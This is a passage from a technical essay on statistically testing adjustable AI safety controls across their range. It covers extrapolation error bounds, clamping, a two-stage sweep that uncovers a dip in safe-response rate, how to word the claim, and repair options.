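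The problem remains even if the evaluator has chosen the right family of curves. Rescale the settings so that the trained range runs from −1 to 1, and call the rescaled setting $u$. Suppose the true curve and the fitted curve are both polynomials of degree $n$ and differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside the range. By Chebyshev's inequality for polynomials, their difference at a setting $u > 1$ is at most

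$$\varepsilon\, T_n(u), \qquad T_n(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(u+\sqrt{u^2-1}\big)^n + \big(u-\sqrt{u^2-1}\big)^n\Big]$$

Some polynomials reach this limit, so no better general bound exists. For a trained range of 0.2 to 0.8 and an error of 3 points inside it, the possible errors outside, in percentage points, are:

| Degree | At 0.83 ($u = 1.1$) | At 0.95 ($u = 1.5$) | At 1.00 ($u = 1.67$) |
|---|---|---|---|
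| 1 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 27.0 | 40.6 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 70.5 | 121.5 |

Extrapolating slightly beyond the trained range is tolerable with any of these polynomial degrees. At a setting of 1.00, a quartic that fits well inside the range gives no information about the rate, because its error could reach 100 percentage points, enough to cover every possible rate. These error limits apply only if the true curve is a polynomial of the assumed degree.

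#### Designs for extrapolation

An evaluator who can test only inside the range can choose the settings that best predict a point outside it. The statisticians Hoel and Levine found these settings in 1964 for polynomials with equal noise at every setting. They are the points inside the range where $T_n$ reaches 1 or −1, which for a quadratic are the two ends and the middle. The best share of responses at each setting depends on the target. To predict the rate at 0.95 with a quadratic fitted on the range 0.2 to 0.8, the best split is 11% of responses at 0.2, 36% at 0.5 and 54% at 0.8.

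The standard error of the prediction is then $T_n(u)\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single response and $N$ is the total number of responses. With 3,000 responses and $\sigma$ at its maximum of 50 points, the standard error is 3.2 points for a quadratic. Dividing the responses equally among the three settings would require 28% more responses for the same precision. For a quartic with its own best design, the standard error is 21 points, and matching the quadratic's precision would take 45 times as many responses.

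These designs therefore depend heavily on the assumed degree and, like the D-optimal design, give no way to check it. In the made-up curve, the quadratic through the rates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 predicts a rate of 116% at 0.95, which is impossible. Collecting more responses would shrink the standard error around that prediction but not fix it.

### What each assumption buys

To set a lower bound on safety outside the tested range, an evaluator has to assume something about how the safe-response rate changes there. Suppose the rate is 95% at a setting of 1, the highest tested, and an operator wants to use 1.2.

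| Assumption | What follows at 1.2 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is monotone | At least 95% | This is the property in doubt |
| The rate changes by at most 2 per unit | At least 55% | The limit must hold where nobody has tested |
| Each step up adds no more than the last, and the rate at 0.8 was 93% | At most 97% | No floor |
| The curve is a quadratic, known to within 3 points from 0 to 1 | Within 8.8 points of the fitted value | The true curve may have another shape |
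| None | Anything from 0% to 100% | |

Monotonicity gives the strongest lower bound on the rate, but also the least independent one. It gives no lower bound for settings below the tested range. If the rate at the lowest tested setting is 52%, monotonicity implies only that rates at lower settings are no higher than 52%.

A limit $L$ on the rate of change gives a floor that drops with distance $d$ from the last tested setting:

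$$f(1+d) \ge f(1) - L\,d$$

With $L = 2$, the floor is 85% at a setting of 1.05, 75% at 1.1 and 55% at 1.2, and reaches zero at 1.475. If the evaluator also tested 1.2 and found 95% there, the earlier bound for two tested settings would guarantee at least 75% between them.

The harder question is how to estimate $L$. A slope measured inside the range can be far too small for use outside it. If an evaluator estimated $L$ in the flat part of one of Peng and colleagues' safety basins, the resulting lower bound would wrongly stay almost level past the basin's edge.

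### Clamp, refuse or test further

The cheapest precaution is to clamp the control, which means replacing any request outside the approved limits with the nearest approved setting:

$$s_{\text{used}} = \min\big(\max(s,\, s_{\min}),\, s_{\max}\big)$$

If settings on the made-up curve are clamped to between 0.2 and 0.8, a request for 1.0 produces a safe-response rate of 88% instead of 79%. A request for 0.9 also produces 88%, two percentage points below the rate without clamping. The effective curve is flat outside the limits, so it can't reverse there.

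Clamping can also mislead operators. If the trained range ends at 0.8, someone who responds to an incident by moving the control from 0.8 to 1.0 will see no change in behaviour and may wrongly conclude that the model can't be made safer by other means either. The software should therefore report the setting it actually used.

The best upper limit is sometimes below the top of the trained range. Nguyen and colleagues capped the reward requested from RvS at either the highest reward in the data or 80% of it. The lower cap worked better on one walking dataset and the higher one on two others. An evaluator should choose the limit based on test results, and repeat the tests if the developer retrains the model.

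With several objectives, capping one weight changes the others because the weights must sum to 1. If the request is 0.95 for safety, 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.01 for humour, and safety is capped at 0.8, keeping the other two in proportion gives 0.16 and 0.04. But separate caps can't exclude a poorly covered region in the middle of the triangle of possible weights. The software could instead use the nearest tested combination, but this gives the operator coarser control.

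Refusing out-of-range requests avoids confusion about which setting is in use. However, an automated system that sends an invalid value may stop working, perhaps during the incident that prompted the change. Returning an error and keeping the last valid setting is a sensible compromise. Refusal is particularly suitable for negative safety weights, since anyone requesting one is unlikely to be trying to make the model safer.

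The remaining option is to test beyond the trained range and extend the claim as far as the results allow. For the made-up curve, testing 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 would take 4,000 responses, 1,000 at each setting. The evaluator would find 90% at 0.90 and 79% at 1.00, and could then move the upper clamp from 0.8 to 0.9. The claim would still need an assumption about the untested settings in between. With $L = 2$, the results at 0.80 and 0.90 alone allow a rate as low as 79% between those settings, and adding the result at 0.85 strengthens that guarantee.

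These tests should measure more than the outcome the operator wants to improve. Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason to include multi-turn conversations, and the garbled refusals in Liu and colleagues' examples are a reason to count broken text separately. A steering multiplier has no natural maximum, so the evaluator must also decide where to stop. Once the text starts to break down, testing stronger settings is rarely worthwhile, and the operator should clamp the multiplier at a tested setting below that point.

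## What would a complete test look like?

An evaluator can test a safety control in two stages, first sweeping the whole range for drops in safety, then retesting any suspicious stretch with new prompts. In an invented example, a developer has trained a preference-conditioned model at safety weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the remaining weight on helpfulness. The developer wants to tell operators that raising the safety weight never makes the model noticeably less safe.

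Before collecting any responses, the evaluator writes down the outcome (the safe-response rate on harmful requests), the largest tolerable fall (5 points), the statistical tests and a rule that any significant fall leads to a second stage. Without this plan, an evaluator who saw a fall of 9 points could then decide that 10 was tolerable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends this kind of preregistration in its *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators.

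### Stage one: the whole range

The evaluator tests the five trained settings and the four midpoints between them. At each setting, the evaluator gives the model the same 400 harmful prompts and samples one response per prompt.

| Safety weight | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained setting | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
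| Safe-response rate | 52% | 58% | 66% | 72% | 80% | 71% | 88% | 91% | 95% |

The trained settings alone give 52, 66, 80, 88 and 95%, rising at every step. A developer who tested only those settings would have needed 1,600 fewer responses, but would have concluded that the control was monotone. The rank correlation over all nine settings is 0.95, which would hardly have suggested a problem either.

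But the rate drops by 9 points between 0.5 and 0.625. Even if the evaluator ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of responses as independent, the fall is about three standard errors:

$$z = \frac{0.80-0.71}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.80\times 0.20}{400}+\dfrac{0.71\times 0.29}{400}}} \approx 3.0$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.0015. Multiplying it by eight, because the sweep has eight steps, gives about 0.012, so the fall is still significant at the 5% level.

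Pairing the responses by prompt makes the evidence stronger. Suppose 56 of the 400 prompts went from a safe response to an unsafe one and 20 went the other way. The difference is still 36 prompts, or 9 points, but its standard error falls from 3.0 points to 2.1, and $z$ rises to 4.2.

The best monotone fit hides the fall by replacing the rates at 0.5 and 0.625 with their average, 75.5%, and leaves the other seven rates unchanged. The rates at the other three midpoints lie between those of their neighbours, so the model seems to handle most untrained weights well. The evaluator therefore spends the rest of the budget between 0.5 and 0.75.

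### Stage two: the suspicious stretch

The evaluator writes or samples 800 new harmful prompts of the same kinds and runs them at five settings, two of which are new.

| Safety weight | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-response rate | 80% | 74% | 70% | 81% | 88% |

The rate falls by 10 points from 0.5 to 0.625, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 14, again ignoring the pairing, so the whole interval lies above the tolerable fall of 5 points. The rate falls 6 points in the first half of that step and 4 in the second, so the fall looks gradual at this spacing. By 0.6875 the rate returns to its level at 0.5.

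Like any fall found by searching, this one needs to be retested on new prompts. Even if the true curve were flat, with a standard error of 3 points on each measured step, the worst of eight steps would show an average fall of more than 4 points. The original 400 prompts might also happen to include an unusual number that the model handles badly at 0.625, and sampling new responses to the same prompts wouldn't correct for that.

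The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to choose prompts and model settings on one set of test items and report results on another. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result. The invented evaluator roughly reverses this split, using 400 prompts for the search and 800 for the retest, because the retest has to measure the size of the fall precisely. The network also notes that the number of items in each set usually matters more than the percentages.

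Researchers who steer models have adopted the same separation, but for a narrower purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering vectors and sycophancy, swept nine multipliers on half of its questions, then fixed one multiplier for each vector and tested its effect on the other half. This prevents the choice of multiplier from inflating the result, but it tests only the chosen strength on held-out questions. To make a claim about the range, an evaluator has to keep several settings in the second stage.

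The two stages cost

$$9 \times 400 + 5 \times 800 = 7{,}600 \text{ responses}$$

This leaves out the human labels needed to check whether the judge makes the same errors at 0.5 and 0.625, and a separate sweep on harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.

### The claim the evidence supports

The developer can't say that the control is monotone. The evaluator could instead write:

> We measured the share of harmful requests that got a safe and coherent response, using 400 prompts for the full sweep and 800 new ones for the retest. The rate was 52% at a safety weight of 0 and 95% at a weight of 1. Among the tested weights of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, we can rule out a fall of more than 5 points from any lower weight to any higher one. We found a reversal between 0.5 and 0.6875, with the rate falling by 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14) from a weight of 0.5 to 0.625. Tested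 weights were 0.0625 apart between 0.5 and 0.75 and 0.125 apart elsewhere, so we could have missed a narrower dip. We make no claim about weights above 1.

The evaluator dropped 0.625 from the list of weights after seeing its result, so the claim about the other eight has to allow for that choice. Correcting for all 36 pairs of settings in the sweep does this. After the correction, the largest fall consistent with the data between any two of the eight is 4.5 points, which is just inside the limit. It occurs between weights 0 and 0.125, where the measured rate rose by 6 points. Even with that rise, the claim would have failed at this step if the test had used 300 prompts instead of 400.

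The sentence about spacing is probably the one operators most need, and it is easy to leave out. If the rate can change by 2 points for every 0.01 of the weight, the results at 0.75 and 0.875 don't rule out a rate of 77% somewhere between them. The evaluator has no evidence of such a dip, but an operator who runs the model at 0.8 would be using an untested setting.

The last sentence matters if the software accepts weights above 1, which lie outside the trained range.

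Whoever publishes the claim should also report the model version, the sampling temperature, the exact wording of the safety prompt and the judge's instructions. Without these, another evaluator who gets 80% at 0.625 can't tell whether the dip has disappeared or the test has changed.

### Three repairs, and what to retest after each

#### Retrain near the dip

The developer could add 0.625 to the trained settings, or draw training weights from anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75. Either change will help if the model is under-trained in that range. It may not help if the training objective itself causes the reversal, for example through its penalty for moving away from the reference model.

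The developer can check before retraining. Suppose the training reward models give the responses at 0.5 an average of 3.0 for safety and 2.0 for helpfulness, and the responses at 0.625 an average of 2.4 and 2.1. Scored with a safety weight of 0.625, the two sets earn

$$0.625 \times 3.0 + 0.375 \times 2.0 = 2.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.625 \times 2.4 + 0.375 \times 2.1 = 2.29$$

Before the penalty, the model would score higher at 0.625 if it behaved as it does at 0.5. Unless the penalty for that behaviour is at least 0.34 larger than the penalty for its current behaviour, training has fallen short and more of it should help. If the current responses at 0.625 score higher once the penalty is included, the developer should consider changing the objective.

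Retraining invalidates all the earlier results, because one set of parameters produces the behaviour at every setting. The dip could disappear at 0.625 and turn up at 0.3. The new sweep would cover six trained settings and the five midpoints between them, which now include 0.5625 and 0.6875. The two stages would take 8,400 responses with the same numbers of prompts as before. All the prompts should be new, since the developer has seen how the old model failed on the old ones.

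#### Remap the control

The developer could leave the model alone and change what the operator's dial does. If $d$ is the number on the dial, from 0 to 1, the software can skip the bad stretch by using the weight

$$w(d) = \begin{cases} 0.75\,d & \text{if } d \le 2/3 \\ 0.75\,d + 0.25 & \text{if } d > 2/3 \end{cases}$$

A dial setting of 0.6 now gives a weight of 0.45, and 0.7 gives 0.775. As the dial passes two thirds, the weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.75 and the safe-response rate from 80% to 88%. The jump is in the right direction, but operators should know about it.

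The earlier results still hold for the weights that remain, because the model hasn't changed. The evaluator should check that the software sends the intended weight and then test more closely on both sides of the gap, for example at 0.4375, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8125. With 800 prompts, that takes 3,200 responses. The developer also has to deal with saved settings, because an operator who had stored 0.9 would now get a weight of 0.925, and one who had stored 0.5 would get 0.375, which is 8 points less safe.

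#### Offer only tested settings

The third repair is to replace the dial with a few tested settings, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Operators can't choose anything in between, so nobody has to assume how untested settings behave. Control becomes coarser, because each step changes the safe-response rate by 7 to 14 points.

The weights 0.5 and 0.75 already have results from both stages. Running the other three weights on the 800 prompts from stage two would take 2,400 responses and allow paired comparisons across all five weights.

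| Repair | Earlier results that still hold | New responses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | None | 8,400 | A new dip may appear elsewhere |
| Remap | Those for the remaining weights | 3,200 | Untested weights remain, and saved settings change meaning |
| Menu | All those on the menu | 2,400 | Coarse control |

The menu is the sensible choice if operators are already using the control, because the developer can introduce it immediately and retrain later. Any of the three can change how often operators see harmless requests refused, so the sweep of harmless prompts needs the same updates.

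### What existing guidance asks for

Neither the EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models nor the international network's guide contains a request to test an adjustable safety control across its range. Both mostly treat a safeguard as either on or off.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in 2025, is part of a voluntary code that gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must test their safety mitigations at a breadth and depth that match how much their safety case depends on them. They must also compare the risks with mitigations in place against the risks from the fully elicited model. Outside evaluators get access to the model version on the market and the version with the fewest mitigations. These comparisons would resemble testing a control only at its two ends. In the invented example, such a test would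 give 52% and 95% and miss the dip between them.

A developer could still report a sweep under the code. Signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and a known reversal at 0.625 could be one. They must also update their report when further training materially changes the model's behaviour, and complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that triggers an update. Both requirements would apply to the first repair if the retraining was significant enough. These duties concern large-scale risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they may not cover a control for ordinary harmful requests.

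The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether safeguards are "enabled or disabled" and to justify the choice. Its guide is mostly about capabilities and leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. The guide builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. NIST expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

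AI companies' testing instructions cover filters, which can only block more content as the threshold gets stricter. The control in Google's AI Studio is displayed as a slider with four positions, and Google advises developers to "test carefully" to find the right one. Microsoft advises its customers to repeat their measurements after adding a filter. Neither company specifies which levels to compare or how many prompts to use. This is a small omission for filters, but Google's *Safety and content filters* notes that filters don't directly influence the model's behaviour and refers readers who want to steer the model to system instructions. Stricter system instructions aren't guaranteed to have a stricter effect.

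The closest thing to a request for a tested range is in a research paper by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. It proposes that anyone who claims to control a model's safety through its internal features should report a "validated operating range". The researchers edited features in two models that process images and text, and measured an internal signal of harm that arises from the combination of image and text. In LlavaGuard, a content moderation model, clamping about four to eight features suppressed the signal without disrupting how the model handled harmless inputs. In Qwen3.5, deleting a few features suppressed the signal, but deleting more brought it back, and they found no stable range to report. The proposed protocol doesn't specify how closely to space the tests, so one evaluator could validate a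 range with three settings and another with thirty.
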